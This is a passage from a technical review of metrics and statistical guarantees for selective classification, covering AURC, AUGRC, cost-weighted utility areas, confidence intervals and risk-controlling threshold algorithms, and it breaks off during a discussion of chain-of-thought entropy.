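Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) derive these weights in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* to show how strongly the most confident errors dominate AURC. For large $n$, $w_i$ is close to $\frac{1}{n}\ln(n/i)$, which rises steeply towards the top of the list. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in the most confident one adds about 14 times as much to AURC as an error in the middle of the list.

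The effect of reordering is more uneven still. Moving an error from rank $i$ to rank $i+1$ lowers AURC by $1/(ni)$, so a swap between ranks 1 and 2 changes AURC 5,000 times as much as a swap between ranks 5,000 and 5,001.

Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration*, write the same weighting for a whole population. If $G(s)$ is the share of inputs with a confidence score of at most $s$, then

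$$\text{AURC} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1 - G(s)) \cdot \text{loss}\big].$$

Here $1 - G(s)$ is the coverage at which the system starts to accept an input with score $s$. They object to the very large weights at the top because the order among highly confident predictions usually means little. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* defends the same weights because the most confident predictions remain in the accepted set at almost every threshold. Both points are correct. A confident error affects nearly every operating point, but whether it ranks first or fiftieth matters only if the system runs at very low coverage.

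In the earlier example with ten predictions, system A is wrong at ranks 3 and 9 and system B at ranks 7, 8 and 10. A's two errors add 0.143 and 0.021, for an AURC of 0.164. B's three errors add 0.048, 0.034 and 0.010, for an AURC of 0.092, which is less than A's error at rank 3 adds by itself.

### The perfect ranking and E-AURC

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because the system has to accept its wrong predictions eventually. Let $e$ be the classifier's error rate at full coverage. By the oracle ceiling, a perfect ranking has a selective risk of zero up to coverage $1-e$ and of $1 - (1-e)/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The area is

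$$\text{AURC}^{*} = \int_{1-e}^{1}\left(1 - \frac{1-e}{c}\right)dc = e + (1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

For small error rates this is close to $e^2/2$. It is 0.0013 for a classifier with 5% errors and 0.0215 for one with 20%.

E-AURC, the excess area, is AURC minus this minimum. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv intended it to measure the ranking alone, with the effect of accuracy removed. Galil and colleagues showed that it still depends on accuracy. The clearest case is a score with no information at all, whose flat curve gives an AURC of $e$ and an E-AURC of

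$$e - \text{AURC}^{*} = -(1-e)\ln(1-e).$$

A classifier that ranks its predictions at random has an E-AURC of 0.049 if it is 95% accurate, 0.179 at 80% accuracy and 0.306 at 60%. The most accurate of these therefore appears to rank six times better than the least accurate, although all three rank at random. E-AURC for random ranking peaks at an accuracy of about 37% and falls below that, so a classifier that is right 10% of the time gets 0.230 and appears to rank better than the one that is right 60% of the time.

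Cattelan and Silva divide E-AURC by its value for a random ranking, so that a perfect ranking scores 0 and a random one scores 1 at every accuracy. For a given classifier, however, the result is a linear rescaling of AURC. The most confident errors therefore dominate it just as they dominate AURC, as Traub and colleagues point out.

### Generalized risk and AUGRC

Traub and colleagues trace the problem to the quantity being averaged, selective risk, which is what a patient wants to know once the system has answered. They argue that a developer comparing methods before any threshold exists needs the generalized risk instead, which measures how often an input will lead to an undetected error.

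AUGRC is the generalized risk averaged over all coverages. An error at rank $i$ adds $1/n$ to the generalized risk at each of the $n-i+1$ coverages that include it, so

$$\text{AUGRC} = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{n-i+1}{n^2}\,e_i.$$

(The paper's appendix prints $n-i-1$, which is a mistake.) The weight now falls linearly, so moving an error down one place in the ranking lowers AUGRC by $1/n^2$ regardless of where the error starts. The table compares the two weightings for a test set of 10,000 predictions.

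| Rank of the error | Added to AURC (× 1/10,000) | Added to AUGRC (× 1/10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.79 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 9,000 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

AUGRC also has a simple form in terms of accuracy and correctness AUROC. Draw two inputs at random and use the second one's score as the threshold. The average generalized risk is then the probability that the first input is wrong and has the higher score. This can happen in two ways. Either the second input is correct, which has probability $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})(1-\text{AUROC})$, or both are wrong and the first happens to rank higher, which has probability $\frac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2$. Together,

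$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

Traub and colleagues give this formula but describe AUGRC as the probability that, of two randomly drawn inputs, either both are misclassified or one is misclassified and outranks the correctly classified one. That probability is twice the AUGRC. With random scores, for instance, the formula gives $\frac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})$, while the event they describe has probability $1-\text{acc}$.

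The second term is the AUGRC of a perfect ranking. Subtracting it leaves the ranking term, which still contains the factor $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$. For random scores, the ranking term is 0.08 at 80% accuracy and 0.12 at 60%, so an "excess AUGRC" would have the same kind of fault as E-AURC. Dividing the ranking term by $\text{acc}(1-\text{acc})$ leaves $1-\text{AUROC}$.

The formula implies that AUGRC and AUROC rank methods identically when accuracy is equal, so AUGRC adds nothing to AUROC when a study ranks several confidence scores for one fixed classifier. When accuracy differs, the formula determines how much a change in accuracy counts relative to a change in AUROC. For a classifier with 80% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.9, raising accuracy by one percentage point improves AUGRC about as much as raising AUROC by 0.016. At 95% accuracy and the same AUROC, the equivalent increase is about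 0.029. No operator chose these ratios, so they may not suit a particular application.

The two areas are more closely related than this dispute suggests. Generalized risk is selective risk times coverage, so

$$\text{AURC} = \int_0^1 R(c)\,dc, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \int_0^1 c\,R(c)\,dc.$$

AURC and AUGRC add up the same selective risks and differ only in how they weight them, so choosing between the metrics means choosing how much each operating point counts. AURC weights all coverages equally, while AUGRC weights each selective risk in proportion to its coverage. Operating points below 10% coverage therefore carry 10% of the total weight in AURC but 1% in AUGRC, and those below 50% carry 50% and 25%.

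### Five requirements and three toy rankings

Traub and colleagues set out five requirements for a metric that covers all thresholds:

1. It should reflect both the classifier's performance and the quality of the ranking.
2. Improving either of these while the other stays fixed should improve the metric.
3. The ranking part should measure how many swaps separate the ranking from a perfect one, as AUROC does.
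4. It should work with any confidence score, including one that comes from outside the classifier.
5. It should work with losses other than a simple right or wrong.

By their assessment, only AUGRC meets all five requirements. AUROC ignores accuracy and needs a binary loss. The Brier score and log-likelihood, two standard measures of predicted probabilities, also measure calibration and apply only to scores that come directly from the classifier's output. An earlier metric, the area under a curve of F1 scores, falls as accuracy rises above about 56%, even when the ranking is perfect. A classifier that is always right scores 0.61, lower than the 0.71 for one that is right 56% of the time.

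AURC fails the second and third requirements. The paper shows this with three rankings of 20 predictions. The first two have the same accuracy and AUROC but different AURCs. The third has lower accuracy and AUROC than the first but a better AURC. The following rankings show the same pattern, with errors placed to make the results easy to check.

| Ranking | Errors at ranks | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | AUGRC |
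|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 20 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.182 | 0.053 |
| Y | 10, 11 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.072 | 0.053 |
| Z | 9, 10, 11 | 85% | 0.47 | 0.116 | 0.083 |

X has the worst AURC of the three because its most confident prediction is wrong. X and Y have the same AUGRC, and Z has the worst.

Whether AURC orders X and Y correctly depends on the operating point. Up to 45% coverage, Y has accepted no errors and X has accepted one. At 25% coverage, X's selective risk is 20% and Y's is zero, a large difference that AURC reflects. From 55% to 95% coverage, X is the better ranking, with one accepted error against Y's two. At 80% coverage, X's risk is 6.3% and Y's is 12.5%. An operator who wants few but safe answers would prefer Y, which has the better AURC, while one who needs most inputs answered would prefer X. Scoring the two as tied would suit neither operator.

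The second requirement also builds AUROC into the test, because AURC violates it only if "quality of the ranking" means AUROC, which counts every swap equally. AURC's weights are all positive and decrease with rank, so AURC falls, as it should, whenever an error moves further down the list or is corrected without changing the order. Someone who thinks swaps near the top deserve more weight has no reason to accept the second and third requirements in this form.

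Because of the same property of the weights, a system whose risk-coverage curve dominates another's has both a lower AURC and a lower AUGRC. The two metrics can therefore rank two systems differently only if the systems' curves cross.

### Re-scoring a benchmark

To find out how often the choice of metric matters in practice, Traub and colleagues re-scored FD-Shifts, a 2023 benchmark that tests how well confidence scores detect the failures of image classifiers. They compared 13 scores on six datasets: house numbers (SVHN), small photographs (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), camera-trap pictures of wildlife (iWildCam), broad object categories (BREEDS) and microscope images of lymph-node tissue (CAMELYON-17). The scores included the maximum softmax probability, the softmax entropy, several that average repeated runs with random parts of the network switched off, and several that require special training.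 On most datasets, the results are averages over five training runs.

"Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems" ranked the methods on 500 bootstrap samples of each test set, each drawn with replacement and equal in size to the original. By average rank, the top three methods under AUGRC differed from the top three under AURC on five of the six datasets. Pairwise significance tests, corrected for multiple comparisons, indicated that the order under each metric was stable. The paper concludes that the change comes from the metrics and not from chance in the test data.

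The headline figure of five out of six overstates the practical difference, partly because the main comparison uses settings chosen separately for each metric for some methods, such as whether to train with dropout. It therefore sometimes compares different trained networks. The paper also ranks the methods on the original test sets with the same settings under both metrics. In those rankings, the set of top three methods differs between the metrics only on CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

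The second reason is that many of the methods are nearly tied. On CAMELYON-17, the four best AUGRC values lie between 0.00346 and 0.00347. On BREEDS, a dropout-based version of the maximum softmax probability drops from third place by AURC to seventh by AUGRC, but the AUGRC values for fourth to seventh place all lie between 0.00686 and 0.00689. A significance test over bootstrap samples can confirm that such an order is stable without showing that the gaps are large enough to matter.

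CIFAR-10 provides the most substantial reversal. It involves two methods:

- DeepGamblers trains a classifier with an additional output for "reserving" its bet, and the confidence score comes from that output.
- The other method runs a network repeatedly with dropout and measures the entropy of the averaged prediction.

DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and a higher AUROC than the dropout entropy, but a worse AURC. Among all 13 methods, DeepGamblers ranked eighth by AURC and third by AUGRC, while the dropout entropy ranked fifth by AURC and seventh by AUGRC.

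A handful of images caused this. DeepGamblers misclassified 446 of the 10,000 test images, and only four of those errors were among the most confident 27%. Selective risk at that coverage was about 0.15%, but the four errors produced tall spikes at lower coverage. Errors ranked this high can have a large effect on AURC. With 446 errors, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.0010, and moving one error from the bottom of the ranking to the top adds another 0.00098, almost doubling it. The same move raises AUGRC by about a tenth.

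Traub and colleagues looked at the confident errors of both methods and found images that were highly ambiguous or mislabeled. In those cases the classifier may have been right and the test set wrong. AURC is thus especially sensitive to label noise, since a good classifier tends to be most confident on the images where a wrong label raises AURC most. This is a stronger argument against AURC than the violated requirement. It also suggests inspecting the few most confident errors before trusting a comparison, which takes little effort under any metric.

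Dropout entropy can still be a good choice for some users despite the reversal. Because the two metrics disagree, the two curves must cross, so each method has the lower risk over some range of coverage. If the labels of those four images had been correct, an operator who wanted only the safest tenth of the answers would have had good reason to avoid DeepGamblers.

### Operating points that an average hides

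AUGRC weights the operating points differently from AURC but still averages over points that a given user may never choose. The summaries for the ten-prediction example compare as follows.

| Summary | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.164 | 0.092 |
| E-AURC | 0.133 | 0.027 |
| AUGRC | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Mean selective risk, 50% to 70% coverage | 17.0% | 4.8% |
| Mean selective risk, 80% to 100% coverage | 18.2% | 25.7% |

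(The closed formula gives AUGRCs of 0.09 and 0.065 here. It omits a term of $(1-\text{acc})/2n$, which vanishes in large test sets.) B ranks first on all three areas, so a clinic that must answer at least 80% of its cases would choose the wrong system if it relied on any of them.

A model can also score better on AURC and AUGRC but fail to meet a strict risk limit that a worse-scoring model meets. The two stock-market forecasters that Galil and colleagues describe have AURCs of 0.05 and 0.23, and AUGRCs of 0.025 and 0.18. Both metrics strongly favour the first forecaster, which is accurate but cannot rank, although an investor who cannot tolerate a 5% risk can use only the second. Galil and colleagues also found a real pair like this in their survey of 523 ImageNet classifiers. The model with the better AURC could not reach 95% selective accuracy at any coverage, while the other exceeded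 it at every coverage below half.

AUROC avoids the influence of accuracy, but this means a model can score well even when few of its answers are correct. Jiang and colleagues report that the language model Qwen2.5-VL-32B separated its correct and incorrect diagnoses of very rare diseases with an AUROC of 0.90. Only 4.3% of those diagnoses were correct, so even an oracle that ranked every correct diagnosis first would reach only 43% accuracy at 10% coverage.

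The researchers disagree mainly about whether to measure ranking separately from accuracy. Galil and colleagues want them separate, because otherwise a developer cannot tell whether a better area came from a better confidence score or a better classifier. Traub and colleagues want both in one number, because many methods that change the confidence score also retrain the classifier and can make it worse. A study can satisfy both by reporting accuracy and AUROC. In a large test set, a reader can compute AUGRC from these two, but cannot compute either of them from AUGRC alone. Readers cannot compute AURC from accuracy and AUROC, as rankings X and Y show.

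Users who know roughly where they will operate can restrict the average. Galil and colleagues define a partial area as the mean selective risk over a chosen set of coverages, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC for the same purpose. The last two rows of the table are partial areas, and they reverse the order of A and B. Restricting the range also moderates the weight on confident errors. If the range runs from coverage $c_0$ to 1, the system has accepted every prediction in the top $c_0$ at all the coverages in question, so errors there all count equally. Their weight, relative to $1/n$, is

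$$\frac{-\ln c_0}{1-c_0}.$$

For coverage from 80% to 100%, this is 1.12, compared with 9.79 for the top error in a full AURC over 10,000 predictions. Zhou and colleagues use this construction to train networks. They average selective risk over low-confidence thresholds only, deliberately ignoring the order among the most confident predictions. Between 80% and 100% coverage, the choice between selective and generalized risk also matters little, because generalized risk is 0.8 to 1 times selective risk.

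A partial area still requires a range, and the result can depend on where that range ends. When the requirement is a single point, such as at most 5% risk, coverage at that risk is the direct measure. Developers can also optimise the area itself. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* trains language models with a reward based on the AURC weights, adding the weight of an answer's rank if the answer is correct and subtracting it if the answer is wrong. Training a 7-billion-parameter model this way on a question-answering dataset gave an AURC of 0.44 on that kind of question, compared with 0.51 when training rewarded calibration and 0.56 when it rewarded only correct answers.

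The researchers then applied these models to medical exam questions with a required accuracy of 75%, choosing the threshold on one set of questions and testing it on another. The AURC-trained model met the target, with 78.9% accuracy, but answered only 3.0% of the 1,273 test questions, or about 38. The calibration-trained model answered 1.4% and missed the target at 72.2%. The model trained only for correct answers could not reach 75% at any threshold. AURC training was the best of the three at this operating point, but its clear lead in AURC came with very little usable coverage. The paper lists as a limitation that a better AURC does not guarantee better coverage at any particular risk.

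### Errors with unequal costs

The metrics so far count every error equally. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, prove that AURC and E-AURC cannot distinguish systems whose errors have different consequences. In their setting, a correct answer to question $i$ adds 1 to utility, a wrong one subtracts $L_i$, and refusing an answerable question subtracts a fixed $C_R$. They keep a system's most confident answers, replace the rest with refusals, and measure the area under the curve of average utility against the share kept.

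Suppose two systems give identical answers and are both wrong on questions $a$ and $b$, where the error on $b$ costs more. The first system places $a$ at rank $r$ and $b$ further down at rank $s$, and the second has them the other way round. Both have the same sequence of right and wrong answers, so their accuracy, AURC and E-AURC are the same. The first system's utility area is nevertheless larger, by

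$$\frac{s-r}{n^2}\,(L_b - L_a),$$

because it starts giving the more harmful answer only at a higher coverage. The proof applies to any metric that depends only on the sequence of right and wrong answers, which includes AUROC and the usual form of AUGRC.

Unequal error costs can also reverse the order of two systems. Suppose two systems answer ten questions and differ on only two, $a$ at rank 3 and $b$ at rank 9. Of these two, the first system gets only $b$ wrong and the second gets only $a$ wrong. The first system has the better AURC because its error comes later. In the utility area, rank 3 has five times the weight of rank 9. If an error on $a$ costs 1, the second system has the larger utility area when an error on $b$ costs more than 9.

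Lei and colleagues show that replacing each error in AURC with its cost is not enough, because this leaves out the value of a correct answer. Suppose one answer has a 10% chance of being right and an error cost of 0.1, and another has a 90% chance and an error cost of 1. Their expected error costs are 0.09 and 0.10, so the cost-weighted AURC is best when the first answer ranks higher. But if a correct answer is worth 1, the first has an expected utility of only 0.01, while the second has 0.80. The same objection applies to AUGRC, which can also take costs as its loss.

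Unequal costs also undermine the idea of a single threshold on the probability of being right. Under these utilities, the best policy is to answer question $i$ if the probability of a correct answer is at least

$$\frac{L_i - C_R}{1 + L_i}.$$

With $C_R = 2$, a question with an error cost of 4 requires a 40% probability of being correct, and one with an error cost of 14 requires 80%. This is Chow's rule with a separate error cost for each input. If all errors cost the same, the threshold is the same for every question, and the best ranking is again by the probability of being correct. If the system also attempts every question and all of them are answerable, the utility area is a linear function of AUGRC.

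The costs are hard to obtain. Lei and colleagues assembled 15,000 questions, half of them answerable and half requiring a refusal. Language models compared four questions at a time and picked the ones where a failure would have the most and least serious consequences. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting order had a rank correlation of 0.71 with judgements from 25 people, so the costs are plausible but far from exact.

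Their main comparison of 20 language models supports the argument against accuracy better than the argument against AURC. Three models with accuracies between 60.5% and 61.0% on answerable questions had normalised utility areas of 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82. However, the confidence score had only two values, answer or refuse, which leaves little ranking to evaluate. The model with the highest area was also the best of the three at refusing questions that required refusal.

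The ranking of the models also depended on the refusal cost, $C_R$. It was mostly stable for values between 0.5 and 4, began to change more noticeably at 8, and changed substantially from 16 up, where models that answer more readily did better relative to cautious ones.

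## Statistical studies: how precisely a test set fixes an operating point

Every measured risk-coverage curve is an estimate from a limited number of labelled cases. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether one curve is really below another at the operating point of interest, and an operator needs to know whether a threshold that worked on past cases will give the same risk on new ones.

### Few accepted cases, wide intervals

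Suppose a system accepts 200 of 1,000 test cases and gets two of them wrong. Its observed selective risk at 20% coverage is 1%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. If the true risk were 3.6%, two or fewer errors would occur only 2.5% of the time. Only accepted cases say anything about selective risk, so the interval narrows as coverage grows, even if the observed risk stays the same:

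| Coverage of 1,000 cases | Errors / accepted | Observed risk | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 / 100 | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% |
| 20% | 2 / 200 | 1% | 0.1% to 3.6% |
| 50% | 5 / 500 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.3% |
| 100% | 10 / 1,000 | 1% | 0.5% to 1.8% |

An error-free stretch at the left of the curve is also weak evidence of low risk, because zero errors among 50 accepted cases is compatible with a true risk of up to 7%.

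*Knowing When Not to Answer* makes the same point with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average can be from the true mean. For a fixed threshold that accepts $n$ test cases, the chance that observed and true risk differ by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$. The paper concentrates on moderate coverage for this reason. With 200 accepted cases, however, the inequality gives a 95% margin of 9.6 percentage points. The exact binomial interval is better for error rates because it accounts for the low variance of rare errors, which makes it far narrower.

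Coverage is uncertain as well. The threshold that accepted 200 of these 1,000 cases will probably accept between 18% and 23% of the whole population. Neighbouring points on the curve share most of their accepted cases, so a smooth curve can still be too low along a long stretch.

### Comparing two methods on the same cases

Separate intervals are a poor way to compare two systems run on the same test set, because they don't show which errors the systems share. Errors that both systems accept cancel out of the difference, so the evidence comes from cases where only one system accepts an error. Suppose both accept 800 of 1,000 cases. A makes 40 errors (5.0%, interval 3.6% to 6.7%) and B makes 28 (3.5%, interval 2.3% to 5.0%). These intervals overlap however many errors the systems share. If all 28 of B's errors are also A's, the remaining 12 errors are all A's, and two equally good systems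 would produce a split at least that uneven about once in 2,000 tests. If the systems share no errors, the split is 40 to 28, and one at least that uneven happens by chance about 18% of the time.

A paired bootstrap applies this idea to any summary of the curve. The evaluator draws test cases at random with replacement, sorts and scores both systems on the same draw, records the difference, and repeats. *ShiftGuard* did this 2,000 times for its confidence scores on 10,000 images. Entropy's correctness AUROC was 0.0003 higher than that of the maximum softmax probability, with an interval from −0.00002 to 0.0007. The margin on either AUROC alone would be roughly ±0.01, so an unpaired comparison could not have resolved differences close to 0.0003. Adding a feature-distance signal to the two scores lowered AUROC by 0.042, with an interval from 0.035 to 0.049.

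These intervals account only for the choice of test images. *ShiftGuard* trained one network once, and a second training run might have given a result outside the interval.

### Three ways to set a threshold

The simplest way to find coverage at 5% risk is to read it off the test curve. The result describes that test set, but as a forecast of future performance it is biased upwards. The search examines hundreds of thresholds and, of those that pass, keeps the one with the largest coverage, so it favours thresholds where the sample happened to contain few errors. A threshold that accepts 800 cases with a true risk of 5.5% will show an observed risk of 5% or less about 29% of the time. Picking the best of several confidence scores at the same operating point adds a second bias of the same kind.

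A better procedure sets the threshold on held-out validation data and then measures realised risk and coverage on separate test data. In *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024) describe the usual version for a coverage target, which they call coverage-calibration. To accept 80% of inputs, the operator sets the threshold at the confidence score that 80% of validation cases exceed. With 1,000 validation cases, population coverage will usually be between 77.5% and 82.5%, and with 250 it will usually be between about 75% and 85%. They therefore evaluate realised coverage separately from selective risk in their benchmark of 18 methods on 44 datasets, where most differences between methods were not statistically significant.

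When a threshold is chosen to meet a risk target, a separate test set gives an unbiased measurement of the risk, but the choice of threshold is still biased. An operator who picks the loosest threshold with at most 5% observed risk on validation data has a roughly even chance of exceeding 5% in use. The third procedure adds a safety margin that limits this chance to a small value the operator chooses.

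### The guaranteed-risk algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv gave the best-known method of this third kind. The user supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled cases that played no part in training, a target risk $r^*$ and a failure probability $\delta$. The algorithm is a binary search:

1. Sort the cases by confidence and start at the middle one.
2. Accept every case that scores at least as high as the current one. Count the accepted cases $n$ and the errors $s$ among them.
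3. Find the upper bound $b$ on the true risk that solves
$$\sum_{j=0}^{s}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{\,j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{K}, \qquad K = \lceil \log_2 m\rceil.$$
4. If $b < r^*$, move halfway towards the less confident cases. Otherwise move halfway towards the more confident ones.
5. After $K$ rounds, return the last threshold and its bound.

The left side of the equation is the chance of seeing $s$ or fewer errors if the true risk is $b$, so any higher risk would make a count this low very unlikely. Dividing $\delta$ by $K$ accounts for the $K$ thresholds the search examines, which is 13 for 5,000 cases.

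The algorithm guarantees the bound $b$ that it returns, but $b$ can exceed the target $r^*$ because the last threshold examined may have failed. The user therefore has to compare $b$ with $r^*$ or keep the last threshold that passed.

The proof also has a gap because it assumes that each threshold is fixed in advance. After the first round, the search chooses thresholds using the same labels that are used to compute the bound. The second round can reach either of two thresholds and the third any of four, so dividing by $K$ does not obviously cover them all. Dividing by the number of thresholds the search could reach would be safe but would widen the margin.

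A larger problem is that the published bounds do not match the stated failure probability of 0.1%. The headline result, a 2% limit on ImageNet errors at almost 60% coverage, is based on about 14,850 accepted calibration images, of which about 269 (1.81%) were errors. If the true risk were 2%, a sample of that size would contain 269 or fewer errors about 5% of the time. With $\delta = 0.001$ and 15 rounds, the equation gives a bound of about 2.3%. The discrepancy is worse for smaller samples. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, about 12 errors among 1,005 accepted images give a bound of 3.1%, but the paper reports 1.97%.

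The method still works, but its coverage is lower than reported. According to the paper's table, coverage at a valid 2% risk limit on ImageNet is somewhere between 38% and 59%. The measured risk on the other half of the data stayed below the printed bound in all 38 reported settings. Those settings reuse a few test sets, so they provide little evidence about a guarantee meant to fail once in a thousand times.

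### Learn then Test

Learn then Test is a later framework that treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. Its version for selective classification avoids dividing $\delta$ at all:

1. Fix a list of thresholds before looking at any calibration labels.
2. Start with the strictest. Count accepted cases and errors, and compute the same binomial upper bound, but at the full $\delta$.
3. If the bound is at most the target risk, move to the next looser threshold.
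4. Stop at the first threshold whose bound exceeds the target, and use the one before it.

This is valid because the order is fixed. To return an unsafe threshold, the scan must pass the first threshold in the list whose true risk exceeds the target, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This bound holds for a list of any length because it depends only on that one test.

The drawback is that few cases are available at the start of the scan. With a 5% target and $\delta = 5\%$, a threshold needs at least 59 accepted calibration cases to pass if none is wrong, and 93 if one is. A scan that starts at a threshold accepting too few cases stops at once and certifies nothing, even if a looser threshold would have passed easily. The analyst therefore has to choose a starting threshold that accepts enough cases, without using the labels. The problem is worst for scores that assign very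 high confidence to a few wrong predictions.

### What a guarantee costs

The procedures differ in how many errors they tolerate. Suppose a threshold accepts 800 of 1,000 calibration cases and the target risk is 5%.

| Rule for passing | Errors allowed among 800 | Observed risk allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Observed risk at most 5% | 40 | 5.0% |
| Learn then Test, $\delta = 5\%$ | 29 | 3.6% |
| Binary search with 10 rounds, $\delta = 5\%$ | 24 | 3.0% |
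| Correction for 315 rules, $\delta = 5\%$ | 19 | 2.4% |

The last row is the correction in *ShiftGuard*, which tested five confidence scores, 21 thresholds for each and three sizes of calibration set. That makes 315 rules, and *ShiftGuard* divided $\delta$ by 315 so that one guarantee would hold for everything it reported. With 1,000 calibration images, the rule it chose for entropy accepted 846 of them, with 15 errors. The target risk for this rule was 5%, the bound was 4.0%, and the observed risk on the test images was 2.1%, at 84.8% coverage.

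Using the guarantee lowered coverage by at least nine points compared with reading the operating point off the test curve. On the same test images, entropy still had an observed risk of only 4.5% at 94% coverage. Some of this loss occurred because the candidate thresholds were about five points of coverage apart.

The amount of calibration data also changed the comparison between scores. These are the test coverages that each score could certify at the 5% target:

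| Calibration images | Entropy | Three-signal score |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 70.8% | none |
| 500 | 80.6% | 67.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 80.6% |

A score that ranks errors badly leaves more errors in the accepted set, and a small sample magnifies the effect because the bound is wider. At a 10% target with 1,000 images, certified coverage was almost the same for the two scores, at 94.0% and 93.8%. The three calibration sets overlap, so the rows are not independent experiments. Where no rule qualified, *ShiftGuard* reported the risk as undefined rather than zero.

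### Certificates for risk and coverage together

A classifier can easily meet a limit on risk alone by answering almost nothing, so newer methods also certify coverage. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) combines abstention with conformal prediction, which outputs a set of possible labels and uses calibration data to control how often the set misses the right one. One of its two variants recomputes its thresholds for every new input. The other computes them once and adds a correction, which makes it slightly more conservative but much easier to deploy. Both met their coverage and risk targets in the paper's experiments, with almost identical results.

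Yu and Liu (2026), in *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control*, jointly certify an upper limit on selective risk and lower limits on coverage and utility. Utility is the value of accepted answers minus a penalty for abstentions. One data split trains the model, a second fixes a list of threshold pairs, and a third is used once, to certify them. If no pair meets the requirements, the algorithm returns "infeasible".

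Selective risk is hard to bound because it is a ratio whose denominator, the coverage, is itself an estimate. A bound that uses only the range of the loss has a margin proportional to $1/\pi$, where $\pi$ is the minimum coverage. Yu and Liu use a bound that adapts to the observed variance, which reduces this factor to $1/\sqrt{\pi}$. At a minimum coverage of 4%, the two factors are 25 and 5. The improvement matters most at low coverage. On COCO, an image-segmentation dataset, their method certified coverage 22 points higher than the range-based bound did, but the range-based bound did better on ADE20K, another image-segmentation dataset.

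All these guarantees assume that calibration cases and future cases come from the same population. The binomial methods and Yu and Liu's method also require the cases to be independent draws. A new scanner or a new group of patients can break the same-population assumption, and an evaluator cannot detect this from the calibration data. The evaluator must also fix the model, the score and the list of thresholds before anyone uses the calibration labels. An evaluator who certifies five scores separately and then deploys the best must correct for having tested all five.

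Even when the assumptions hold, the guarantee applies to the average risk over accepted cases. If a tenth of the accepted cases come from one hospital and all the errors occur there, an overall risk of 5% means a risk of 50% at that hospital.

### How well a test set fixes the area

AURC, the selective risk averaged over all coverages, is also an estimate when computed on a test set. In *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) asked what the usual calculation estimates and how fast it approaches the population value as the test set grows. In their population formula, $G$ is the share of inputs whose confidence is no higher than a given input's, and that input's loss is weighted by $-\ln(1-G)$, which averages 1 over all inputs.

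On a test set $G$ is unknown, and the rank has to stand in for it. For the prediction at rank $r$ of $n$, counting up from the least confident, Zhou and colleagues derive two estimates of the weight:

$$\hat\alpha = \frac{1}{n-r+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \hat\alpha' = -\ln\left(1-\frac{r}{n+1}\right).$$

The first gives the standard AURC, and the second is always slightly smaller. For an input at a given position in the population, both are biased upwards at low confidence and downwards at high confidence. They are also least precise for the inputs whose errors count most in AURC. The mean squared error of $\hat\alpha$ is about $G/(n(1-G)+1)$. With 1,000 test cases, the typical error is 0.03 for a median input, whose weight is 0.69, and 0.7 for an input at the 99.9th percentile, whose weight is 6.9.

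The biases in the weights almost cancel in the total. If scores have no ties, the expected risk of the $k$ most confident test predictions equals the population risk at a random coverage near $k/n$. Taken over all $k$ from 0 to $n-1$, these random coverages spread evenly between 0 and 1. The expected value of the standard estimate therefore exceeds the population AURC by only

$$\frac{e - R_0}{n},$$

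where $e$ is the error rate at full coverage and $R_0$ is the expected risk among inputs more confident than the top test prediction. For a classifier with 20% errors and 1,000 test cases, this is at most 0.0002, far below the sampling noise.

Zhou and colleagues prove that the error of both estimates shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln(n)/n}$. (The abstract prints a much faster rate, $\sqrt{\ln(n)}/n$, which the proof does not support.) At that rate, going from 1,000 to 4,000 test cases cuts the error by about 45%. They checked this by dividing test sets into batches of 8 to 1,024 cases and comparing each batch with the full set. Both estimates approached the full-set value as batches grew, but the SELE score, a simpler substitute that Franc and colleagues had proposed for training, stayed well below it.

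### Ties, ranges and folds

Two evaluators with the same predictions can report different AURC values because the definition leaves some choices open. The choice of how to order tied scores can distort the result most. If a classifier has 20% errors and every input gets the same score, the expected AURC is 0.20. But if the file lists correct predictions first and the sorting routine preserves that order, the computed AURC is 0.02, the same as for a perfect ranking. *ShiftGuard* avoids this by using the expected risk under a random order within each group of ties.

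*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (Cochran, 2026) shows how such choices can change a conclusion. It repeats Zhao's experiment on language models that solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, the model samples five short completions, and the entropy of their final answers measures how much they disagree. Zhao had proposed a yes-or-no confidence signal based on whether this entropy ever rises from one step to the next. Cochran registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before the main runs, then tested four models on 1,319 school-level problems (GSM8K) and 500 harder ones (MATH-500). The signal again predicted accuracy. On the main model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers with no rise in entropy were more accurate than other answers by 9.6 percentage points on GSM8K and 27.5 on MATH-500.

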